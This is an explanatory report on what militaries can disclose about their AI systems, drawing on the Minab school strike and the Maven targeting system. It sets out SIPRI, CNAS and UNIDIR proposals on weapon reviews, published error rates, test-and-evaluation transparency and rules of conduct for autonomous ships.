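# SIPRI, CNAS and UNIDIR on what militaries can disclose about their AI

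## Why militaries keep AI secret and what disclosure is meant to achieve

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, identify objects in drone footage, plan strikes and steer weapons. Most questions about disclosure concern two kinds of system. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends options, including possible targets, to a human who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States say little about either, usually citing operational security, which means withholding information an adversary could use to predict, evade, copy or defeat their forces. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning whether anyone tested a system properly, whether its use is lawful and how far people control it. Three research institutes, SIPRI in Stockholm, CNAS in Washington and UNIDIR in Geneva, have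 asked what a state could publish without helping an enemy.

### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, and Iranian state media have given a higher figure. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the American company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield and generates courses of action for strike units. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described it this way at a Palantir conference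 two weeks after the strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

The Pentagon has published nothing comparable about what went wrong at Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account, which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review gave to Bloomberg in September. US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017. The entry went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. An analyst had noticed changes at the site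 as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, by contrast, blame the people involved. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for the sake of speed. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account. If users relied on a check that Maven never performed, the remedy is better training and a plain statement of what the software does, but if they overrode warnings, the problem lies with commanders and the pace they set. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, or whether both did in different parts of the system.

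Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role, citing the pending investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the same question that month and have had no public answer. In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly finished report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth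 Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). O'Connor noted that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November.

### Four kinds of information

The Pentagon, or any other military, could publish the policies, procedures, performance figures and technical details of such a system. The danger of publishing them rises roughly in that order.

Policies are the general rules on what AI may do and who must approve it. The United States has had a public one since 2012, Directive 3000.09, which requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An adversary can do little with this. It learns that a person is involved at some point and may try to overwhelm or outpace that person, but it cannot learn from the wording where to direct the attempt. Vague wording makes a policy safe to publish, but it also limits what anyone else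 can learn from it.

Procedures set out how a military carries out its policies, including who reviews a weapon, which tests it must pass, and how old a satellite image may be before someone checks it again. They are more useful to an enemy than policies are because they contain thresholds and timetables. If a force announced that it rechecks every target every ninety days, its opponent would know when to move a missile launcher. Disclosing only that a recheck exists and which officer signs it would carry much less risk. Some procedural facts have almost no military value. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no member of the department's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. The staffing figure is of little apparent use to Iran on the battlefield, but a congressional committee could clearly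 use it.

It is harder to decide whether militaries should disclose performance figures. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later cited. The figures are old and may not be a good guide to the software of 2026, but they show that the risk of disclosure depends on the level of detail. An enemy can learn only that Maven makes mistakes from the overall average, but could use the breakdown by conditions to plan movements for bad weather. Yet a commander or a judge needs that breakdown to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on Maven on a particular day. Secrecy may offer limited protection, though, because armies can find ways to evade automatic targeting without published error rates. A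 Ukrainian drone developer told the same outlet that it catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

Technical details include code, training data and known weaknesses. An adversary with the code or the trained model could copy the system, or run it on its own computers to find paint patterns and decoys that fool it. If it knew the data sources, it could plant false entries in them. A weakness is worth hiding mainly until it is fixed. If Maven did not flag contradictory records in February, for example, keeping that secret mattered much less once Palantir had shipped the repair.

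At present, the public can find out what Maven is for more easily than how often it is wrong. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes official demonstrations in which a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the available aircraft or missiles and orders the strike. It also describes the six baseline capabilities listed in Palantir's documentation. But a Carnegie Endowment interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the programme, opens with the complaint that the government will not explain which systems it uses in war or whether they work.

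### Three audiences

What a military discloses also depends on who is meant to read it. A rival state wants to know whether a machine could start or widen a fight that no government chose. To prevent miscalculation, a government can, for example, give its rival advance notice of a trial of unmanned ships or commit to letting only humans decide on nuclear launch. But a government that wants its forces to look safe usually also wants them to look formidable, and publishing candid error rates makes them look less so.

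Allies and other friendly states have more use for methods, such as how to test an image classifier, what to write into a contract and which failures to look for. Disclosing these methods spreads good practice. Militaries can share them with these states under secrecy agreements, in more detail than they would give a rival, but this doesn't inform citizens or journalists.

A state's own public and its courts need to establish what happened in a particular case and who is responsible, and general statements are of little use for this. Torpey reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack at Minab, and that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Records of what the targeting staff saw, and when, might confirm or rebut this, whereas a published policy on human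 judgment could not.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In one attempt by an outsider to check, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose. Harm can rise for other reasons, such as a heavier campaign, and separating the causes requires knowing which strikes used the software. A US military spokesperson said in March that it had "no way of knowing" this for specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If that is right, some of the information the public lacks is missing because nobody recorded it, rather than because it is secret.

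Disclosure that serves one audience can also backfire with another. Controversy over the American use of AI has fuelled Tehran's claims that the war violates international law, O'Connor writes, and Iran's ambassador raised the issue at the Security Council in late November. A frank report on Minab would serve American voters but also give Iran material to use against the United States. That is a real drawback, but a political one rather than a threat to operational security.

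### Enough to reassure, enough to exploit

The conflict between openness and safety is much older than AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, gave it a formal statement. In their model one state may secretly build a new weapon and a second state watches. The two could agree that the first will refrain, and share what they save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The first state has no reason to cheat so long as

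δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

λ is the chance that one period's effort produces the weapon, k is the cost of that effort, and G is the cheater's gain from the weapon relative to the punishment for getting caught. S is the saving the deal makes possible, δ discounts the future, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating, and the left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose if the weapon appears or the watcher notices the attempt.

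In an invented example, S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and discounting is ignored. If λ is 0.1, the watcher must catch at least 22% of attempts for the deal to hold. If arming is faster, so that λ is 0.2 and nothing else changes, the watcher must catch almost 63%.

That is the minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learn how to attack the base. Past some level of openness, the inspecting state does better by using what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum, and often it is not.

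Their historical cases support this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were; the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". In the Cold War, satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos without permission, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded where a similar 1964 proposal had failed. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which were moved on trucks, American negotiators proposed a sensor at a factory gate that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of the permitted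 ones.

Software worsens the trade-off because it raises the amount a military must disclose to reassure a rival and lowers the amount it can disclose safely. Coe and Vaynman remark that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, since only ships are large objects that look unlike anything civilian. They did not study AI, but the point applies to it too. Satellites cannot observe code, the same image-recognition model may sort parcels or tanks, a copy takes minutes to make, and an update can change a system's behaviour the day after an inspector has left. A rival therefore needs to see more, but the model it would inspect is also the secret to protect. Anyone who can examine the model closely enough to vouch for it can also copy it or look for ways to fool it. A counterpart to the factory-gate sensor would have to test the model and report only whether it passed,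 and the rival would still need some assurance that the tested version is the one in the field.

They also found that Iraq obstructed weapons inspections in the 1990s largely because the inspections exposed Saddam Hussein's personal security arrangements. Washington took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Secrecy with an innocent motive can thus look guilty, with terrible results. The opposite mistake is to accept a security justification for secrecy that mainly hides failings. By the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. When a ministry says that disclosing information about its AI would endanger its forces, someone outside the ministry therefore has to find out whether that is the reason for its secrecy.

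### Confidence-building measures

Most proposals for openness about military AI call for confidence-building measures, which demand less than a verified treaty. These are voluntary steps, such as sharing information or giving notice, that states take to lower the risk of war through misunderstanding. An early example is the teleprinter hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The term came into wide use with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states from Europe and North America agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, so that neighbours would not mistake an exercise for an invasion.

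Neither measure limited any weapon or disclosed how one worked, so neither risked exceeding the ceiling in Coe and Vaynman's model. The floor is also lower, because a state that has promised no limit does not have to prove it is keeping to one. Some floor remains, though, because other states still need a way to check what they are told. Helsinki's signatories could compare an announcement with the tanks that later appeared, but a rival reading a statement about software has little to compare it with. Voluntary reports may also let a reader infer things the author meant to keep secret, a risk Coe and Vaynman mention in passing.

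### The three institutes

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is independent, though Sweden founded it in 1966 and still helps fund it. Foreign ministries and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, have funded studies of military AI there. SIPRI writes for governments and diplomats of all countries, and its proposals concern how states review the legality of new weapons and what error rates they accept.

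The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank founded in Washington in 2007. Grants from foundations, including the Carnegie Corporation and Open Philanthropy, have supported its work on AI. It writes mainly for American officials and legislators, and has looked to arrangements such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement for ways to be open about testing without revealing what a system can do.

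The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous body within the UN that relies mainly on voluntary contributions for funding. Its programme on security and technology has received support from Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft, among others. UNIDIR writes for diplomats from UN member states and has consulted them on which disclosures they would accept, using reporting on biology and outer space as precedents.

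## SIPRI: publishing how weapons are reviewed and what error rates are acceptable

SIPRI has proposed more openness when lawyers review a weapon and when a ministry buys it. The duty to review it comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty leaves the method to each state, and no international body checks the result.

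### Legal weapon reviews

*Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) draws on a SIPRI seminar with officials from six countries to describe how a review usually runs. Lawyers first look for a rule that bans the weapon outright, such as the ban on blinding lasers. If there is none, they apply the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, or do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. If no rule settles the matter, they turn to the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

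A weapon that selects its own targets is harder to review, because the software makes some of the judgements a soldier would have made. The reviewers have to know how reliably the weapon recognises a tank where the army means to use it, and what happens if it fails or someone hacks it. They need test results as well as design documents to find this out. The treaty also covers "means" of warfare, which Boulanin takes to include a surveillance system that processes information for targeting. On that reading, a state bound by the treaty would also have to review a decision-support system like Maven.

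Few states are known to review their weapons. Boulanin counted 12 to 15 with a known review mechanism among the treaty's 174 parties, and put the number at "fewer than 20" in SIPRI's press release, *Implementing Article 36 weapon reviews in the light of increasing autonomy*. Some governments may not know of the duty, or may lack the money and lawyers for it. Others buy their weapons abroad and trust the seller to have checked them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan 2026) still gives a figure of fewer than 20, but takes it from a 2019 article, so the present number is uncertain.

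Boulanin proposed that states describe their review procedures publicly but keep individual reviews confidential. He expected a "virtuous circle" in which states that explain their procedures show that they take the law seriously and help other states set up or improve their own reviews. As more states compare methods, they can work out shared guidance, which should raise confidence in reviews generally. An enemy gains almost nothing from these disclosures. The practical help to other states is the most convincing part of the argument, because a government can copy a good procedure without trusting that the state that published it follows it. UNIDIR has since asked states to score the same kind of disclosure.

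### What nine governments disclosed

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) put the idea into practice in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*. They sent a questionnaire to the responsible authorities and published entries on the United States, New Zealand, Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland, Norway and Sweden. All nine are Western democracies, so the exercise is little evidence of whether China or Russia would answer.

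In Belgium, a commission of six defence ministry staff, including a military doctor and an adviser on weapons treaties, reviews weapons and advises the Chief of Defence. It checks each weapon's normal and foreseeable use against every international rule that binds Belgium, including the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Whoever runs the weapons programme must hand over all available information, and the commission always asks for the manufacturer's technical description. It can also run its own tests or rely on those of other states. Its advice isn't binding, but the Chief of Defence usually follows it.

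The Dutch have had a review committee since 1978. A working group investigates and drafts an opinion, the committee approves it, and the minister makes a decision that binds the armed forces. The committee never accepts a manufacturer's word that a product is lawful. It seeks extra tests where time and money allow, and at least checks the manufacturer's data against open sources.

Neither country disclosed an actual review. Belgium does not classify its reviews but shows them only to people who need to know. The Netherlands applies the same restriction, even among government employees, because its review opinions contain operational information and manufacturers' proprietary data. The United States classifies its review records for much the same reasons. In Sweden and New Zealand, however, the public can request review documents under general access laws and may receive those that are not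 secret. States that refuse to release any reviews could therefore release at least the less sensitive ones.

The Dutch did disclose that very few weapons or types of ammunition had passed review without conditions or restrictions. This suggests that the committee does more than approve whatever the services want, and it doesn't help an enemy because no weapon is named. It is still weak evidence, because the Dutch gave no numbers and a condition might be as minor as a safety distance. They also warn a service early when a refusal is likely, so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else, and a count of final decisions would miss those cases. A yearly count of reviews begun, withdrawn, approved with conditions and refused would be more useful. Publishing it would be safest in countries that review many weapons. Sweden reviews only two or three a year, so a reader could probably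 match them to known purchases.

Some of the procedural answers reveal gaps. The US Army's definition of a weapon system at the time covered only components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", so software that only recommends targets might escape review. The Dutch said that their legal reviews do not usually consider reliability, because the procurement process deals with it. That division makes sense for a rifle, which mainly endangers its user when it jams, but unreliable targeting software may direct an attack at civilians. For this reason, Boulanin had called it essential for reviewers to assess such software's accuracy. Dutch reviewers do consider problems with targeting, so the two processes together may address the risk, depending on what the buyers demand.

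### What buyers tell suppliers

Goussac and Boulanin (2026) examine those demands in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*. They reviewed public statements, policy documents and research, held a closed workshop, and interviewed officials and other experts. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries paid for the work. The paper includes case studies of Ukraine, the United States and Britain, but no test of any system.

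The SIPRI paper starts with the pressure on militaries to buy quickly. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from concept to first delivery, whereas Palantir and the drone maker Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Ukraine lets military units buy from an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products. The American Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and Britain has set a three-year limit for digital programmes.

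Faster buying leaves less time for checks, even though AI needs more of them. A conventional missile or aircraft responds the same way under the same conditions, and engineers have spent decades learning how to test it. Tests of machine learning systems give only partial evidence of how they perform and might fail. Engineers often cannot explain how such a system got from input to output, so the source of a failure is hard to find. Ministries must then choose between waiting for firm evidence and changing how much evidence they require.

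Goussac and Boulanin struggled to establish how governments apply their published principles when they buy this way. Products on Ukraine's marketplace reportedly pass a legal and ethical review, but few details of it are public. Public documents on the American case do not resolve the tension between speed and thorough review. A journalist or member of parliament would probably learn less than Goussac and Boulanin did without their access to officials.

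SIPRI recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers. A ministry would specify "acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation requirements and testing protocols" rather than ask for "reliable" AI. A confidence threshold is the score a detection must reach before the software reports it. Lowering the threshold finds more targets but also produces more false alarms. Testing protocols set out how the supplier or the state will check that the software meets the requirements. CNAS has studied these protocols more closely.

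Goussac and Boulanin's reasons mostly concern efficiency. Suppliers could build in the safeguards from the start, both sides would exchange less paperwork, and purchases would fit a state's legal duties better. A ministry could get most of these benefits by sending the document to bidders in confidence, though open publication would also reach start-ups that have never sold to an army and would not be among the bidders contacted. The two propose no figures and do not discuss what an enemy could learn from published ones, so their case for publishing openly is weaker than their case for telling suppliers.

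Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle because suppliers guard their algorithms. Goussac and Boulanin leave this problem largely to further work, but they do say that a state should never rely on a supplier's claims. It needs its own experts or trusted outside evaluators, and contracts that oblige the supplier to hand over what the testers and lawyers require. In November 2025, Britain began a pilot of this kind, the AI Model Arena, in which the defence ministry compares models against its own benchmarks. Error rates suit such arrangements well because a tester can count a model's mistakes without seeing its code, even if nobody can explain why it made them. However, the count covers only the conditions that were tested.

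### Acceptable and measured error rates

Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish acceptable error rates. An acceptable error rate is a requirement that sets the highest frequency of mistakes a buyer will tolerate under stated conditions. It differs from a measured error rate, which is how often a system actually made mistakes in tests or in use, like the figures for Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024.

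The United States has published an acceptable failure rate for a simpler technology. Under a 2008 policy that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, American forces were to stop using cluster munitions after 2018 if more than 1% of the armed bomblets failed to explode. Until then, senior commanders had to approve any use of munitions above the limit. The published limit gave outsiders a standard to hold the Pentagon to without exposing a weakness in any particular bomb. They could see that the Pentagon had retreated from its commitment when it dropped the 2018 deadline in November 2017.

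Choosing such a number is harder for AI. In 2015, Boulanin asked whether identifying the correct target 80% of the time would be enough, and concluded that this depends on the target, the weapon's effect and the surroundings. The requirement must also specify how sure the buyer wants to be that the system meets it. Suppose the limit is one false alarm per 100 civilian objects. A system just over that limit would still get through 100 independent trials without a false alarm more than a third of the time. The tester needs about 300 trials without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

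Even an accurate rate can mislead. In an invented example, a drone's software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. It detects 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900. The operator therefore receives 95 correct flags and 99 false ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged objects are not military. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 95%, a false-alarm rate of 1%, or an overall accuracy of 99% (9,896 of the 10,000 objects classified correctly). Someone who saw only one of these figures would probably assume that most flags are correct.

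The missing information is how common military objects are. If p is their share of all objects, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

With 1,000 military objects among the 10,000, 91% of the same software's flags would be correct. With only 20, about 16% would be. A supplier can get good results by testing on a range full of tanks, but the same product may do badly over a city. A useful disclosure would give both rates and the mix of objects they were measured on.

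The consequences of a false flag depend on the system. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* explains that an autonomous weapon attacks a civilian it has mistaken for a combatant unless something stops it. With a decision-support system, harm follows only if a person acts on the mistake. If analysts in the example caught 90 of the 99 false flags, nine would remain, but people who have come to trust a machine may catch far fewer. The software's error rate is therefore not the same as the rate of wrongful attacks, and it does not cover faults outside the software. Officials told Bloomberg that in the Minab case, the outdated entry was already in the database. Even a perfect image classifier might not have corrected it.

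The same example shows how much a breakdown by conditions, like the one for Maven, could reveal. Suppose that 90 of the 100 military objects stand in the open and the software finds 89 of them, but only six of the ten under camouflage netting. The average is still 95%, but an enemy could learn from the breakdown that netting raises the chance of escaping detection from about 1% to 40%, and would then cover all his equipment with it.

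False alarm rates, unlike detection rates, don't show an enemy how to hide a tank. Suppose the software wrongly flags 45 of 9,000 civilian objects (0.5%) in open country but 54 of 900 (6%) in towns. The figure for towns matters a great deal to the people who live there. Publishing which objects trigger the mistakes could still help an enemy build decoys that draw fire and waste ammunition. A state could leave out that detail when it publishes a limit on false alarms in towns, and share detection rates under netting or fog only with cleared inspectors.

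### Whether states comply and keep reporting

The main objection to all of SIPRI's proposals is that publishing a procedure or requirement does not prove that anyone follows it. The compendium relies on what governments said about themselves. Buchan notes that Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, most of which probably do not conduct the reviews it requires, so even a binding duty to conduct reviews is weak evidence that they happen. Error limits have the same problem, because the public would see the limit but not the actual error rate. If the software in the example had a 1% limit on false alarms but produced 3%, it would raise 297 false flags instead of 99, and fewer than a quarter of all its flags would be right.

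A published rule makes it easier for overseers to know what to ask. A parliamentary committee that knows which body must sign a review can ask for the date and the signature, and an auditor with clearance can compare the required error rate with the measured one. If nobody can make these checks, the proposed disclosures mostly show what a state intends.

SIPRI's own research shows that voluntary openness also tends to fade. In *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020) examined the schemes states use to report their weapons and military spending. In the early 2000s, over 100 states a year reported their arms imports and exports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, but only 43 of 193 did so for 2018. Reports on military spending fell from a peak of 81 in 2002 to 30 for 2018, and those 30 states accounted for 19% of world military spending. The reports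 were often incomplete or contradicted other sources. For example, the United States reported buying eight warships in 2017 without saying what kind.

Participation in the arms register seems to have recovered since then to around 70 reports a year, though it remains below its earlier level. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 175 states have reported at least once, so getting states to keep reporting is harder than getting them to start. A legal duty to report helps only somewhat. Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, studied the Arms Trade Treaty, which obliges its parties to report arms transfers each year but lets them leave out commercially sensitive or security-sensitive information. By 5 October 2025, 72 of the 113 states that owed a report for 2024 had filed one, or 64%. The rate for 2015, the first year covered, was 70% at a similar stage in 2016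 and has since risen to 87% as late reports came in. Compared at the same stage, the rate has therefore fallen by only about 6 percentage points. Twenty-three states have never filed a report.

Secrecy only partly explains why so few governments report their military spending to the UN. Wezeman and colleagues looked for military budgets in 169 countries and found government figures for 147 of them, while only 30 had reported to the UN. Many governments were evidently willing to publish the information at home but did not submit the international form. Wezeman and colleagues suggest that researchers could combine national publications with the official reports to monitor arms purchases independently. SIPRI could do the same for military AI, much as it did with the compendium, but only where governments publish the information. Goussac and Boulanin cite no state that has published an acceptable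 error rate for AI.

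## CNAS: publishing how military AI is tested without revealing what it can do

A military that keeps its error rates secret can still describe how it looks for errors. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, examined this option in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They were mainly concerned with wars that start by accident, so they intended any disclosure for rival governments more than for courts or citizens. They listed 13 confidence-building measures as "preliminary concepts for future research, discussion, and examination" and said they were not advocating any of them. The measures are not CNAS policy either, because CNAS takes no institutional positions.

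### Why states might test too little

Horowitz and Scharre thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown, because military spending on AI was still modest in 2021 and armies seemed to be adopting it much as they had adopted computers. They worried instead that governments would rush testing. A government that cannot see how carefully its rival tests may fear that the rival will field a new system first, and so cut its own tests short. The rival notices the early deployment and does the same. Both end up with less reliable weapons than they wanted, an outcome Horowitz and Scharre call a "race to the bottom" on safety.

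Their evidence for this is mostly analogy. Commercial pressure seems to have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots, and competition may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. The German case is more an example of a bad bet on new technology than of skipped tests, and none of the examples involves a military testing its AI less because a rival did. The two acknowledge that armies also have reasons to test, because they want weapons that work and have offices whose job is to make sure they do.

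### Publishing the process

Militaries use test and evaluation, a set of trials and analyses, to establish how well and how safely a system works. Horowitz and Scharre suggested that states publish details of how they test and evaluate military AI but withhold the technical capabilities of particular systems. They modeled this on American policy on legal weapon reviews. The United States urges other countries to review their weapons strictly but does not share its own reviews. Because the proposal extends an existing practice, they expected the United States to accept it more readily than anything more intrusive. They also thought that countries wanting to learn from the American military might join in.

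For example, a ministry might disclose that every update to its target-recognition software goes through a fixed series of tests and that an officer outside the programme signs the result. It would withhold the test images, the scores and the conditions in which the software failed.

This could slow the race because a rival that reads the document may worry less about being overtaken by an untested weapon, and its own testers may learn from it. The document will only reassure the rival if the rival believes it. Horowitz and Scharre recognise that a state could praise testing in public and neglect it in private, but argue that this does no harm to states that do as they say. That seems too optimistic, because a state that slows down after believing a false account loses time to the state that lied. In peacetime the loss may be small, since longer testing also gives it better weapons, but just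 before a war it could matter a great deal.

The other testing measures they list are less risky but offer less benefit. National leaders could stress the importance of testing in speeches, governments could agree on common standards, and civilian scientists could work together on AI safety, much as American and Soviet scientists cooperated on the Apollo–Soyuz space mission of 1975.

### Whether a rival's better testing is a danger

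Horowitz and Scharre raise the main objection to their own proposal. If it succeeds, every country learns to test AI better, including potential enemies, who can then field more effective weapons. To partly address this, they suggest sharing only high-level information about the bureaucratic process and withholding technical details that would help an adversary run better tests.

But the remedy also removes much of the benefit, leaving mostly the reassurance. Foreign engineers cannot learn from an organisation chart how to find a fault in an image classifier, so publishing one will not strengthen their weapons, but it will not prevent many of their accidents either. A state that wants its rival to have fewer accidents has to share something useful, and must then decide whether the rival would be more dangerous with reliable AI or with accident-prone AI. The two leave that question open.

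*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) raises the same concern. Horowitz wrote it after two years as a Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities. He thinks the easiest measures would be modern equivalents of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said at a CNAS event in March 2021 that the United States developed the lock and gave the technology to the Soviet Union because nobody wanted a rogue Soviet officer to be able to launch. The lock makes a warhead safer without making it more destructive, but the test that stops an AI drone from attacking a fishing boat may also help it find a warship. Horowitz concedes that it is technically unclear how to separate the two effects.

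No one has measured the quantities that would settle the matter, but a rough inequality shows which ones count. Sharing test methods makes a state safer if

n × r × e × W > w × H.

Here n is the number of encounters a year with the rival's autonomous systems, r is the amount by which better testing lowers the chance of a malfunction in each encounter, e is the chance that a malfunction leads to war, and W is the damage that war would do. On the other side of the comparison, w is the yearly chance that the rival starts a war deliberately, and H is the extra damage its more reliable weapons would do.

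Suppose there are 200 encounters a year, better testing cuts malfunctions from one in 1,000 encounters to one in 5,000, and one malfunction in 50 leads to war. Sharing then lowers the yearly chance of an accidental war by 0.32 percentage points. If the chance of a deliberate war is 2% a year, sharing is worthwhile if H is less than 16% of W. With only 20 encounters a year, the limit falls to 1.6% of W.

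The answer can therefore differ between systems. The case for helping a rival test a nuclear warning system is strong, because a false alarm could be catastrophic and greater accuracy adds little to the damage the rival can do. The case is much weaker for software that guides attack drones, at least for a state that expects to fight the rival. The inequality also leaves out civilians whom the rival's badly tested weapons might kill in a war with someone else.

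### Disclosing behaviour instead of code

Horowitz and Scharre also looked for disclosures that other states could check. Observers nearby can see what a drone does without access to its program, so the two proposed an agreement on the behaviour of autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between warships, gave the two navies ways to signal their movements, and had them meet regularly to discuss problems. The new version could add notice of autonomous deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. States would have to reveal little that is secret, because rivals could already observe most of the behaviour.

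Ideally, a state would hurt itself by breaking such rules. The ban on refusing surrender works this way, since soldiers who expect no mercy fight to the end. A state could also declare a rule on its own, for instance that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires on them. If every state did so, no machine would shoot first. The two compare this to a driver who announces that he will keep to the right and suggests that others do too, which works as long as everyone wants to avoid a crash.

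Visible markings are harder to rely on. A state could use paint, lights, flags or radio signals to show how autonomous a vehicle is, but these wouldn't prove anything about its software. When a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles underneath, by contrast, the other side sees the missiles themselves. "Levels of autonomy" are also hard to define, particularly for systems with several modes, and even operators have misunderstood the automation they were using. A marking that a rival trusted but misread could be worse than no marking.

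The record of such rules is mixed. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. China and the United States signed agreements on naval and air encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre cited the "perceived success" of the 1972 agreement. Horowitz now writes that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly", though he recommends a version for autonomous systems.

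### An uncrewed ship in disputed waters

Suppose country A sends an armed, uncrewed ship to patrol waters that country B also claims. A announces the area and dates of the patrol and tells B that the ship steers itself. A also promises that the ship will stay 500 metres from other vessels and fire only if someone fires on it, and gives B a duty officer's number. A withholds the ship's code, sensor range and weapon performance, and what the ship does when it loses its radio link.

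It is harder to decide whether A should disclose what counts as firing on the ship. If A explains that the ship ignores warning shots across the bow, B learns how close it can safely shoot. If A keeps the definition secret, one of B's captains may fire a warning shot and start a battle.

B can use its own radar and cameras to check where the ship goes and how far it stays from others. If the ship keeps its distance in 100 independent encounters, B can be 95% confident that it breaks the rule less than about 3% of the time. That estimate holds only until A changes the software, and the ship's behavior in quiet encounters may not predict its behavior in a crisis. B cannot test the promise to return fire without shooting, and it cannot tell whether someone ashore is steering the ship.

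A can gain by bluffing about things B cannot check. It may deter attacks by claiming that an unreliable ship will shoot back. It may also have an officer steer the ship provocatively and then blame the software. But B would soon discover a lie about the 500 metres.

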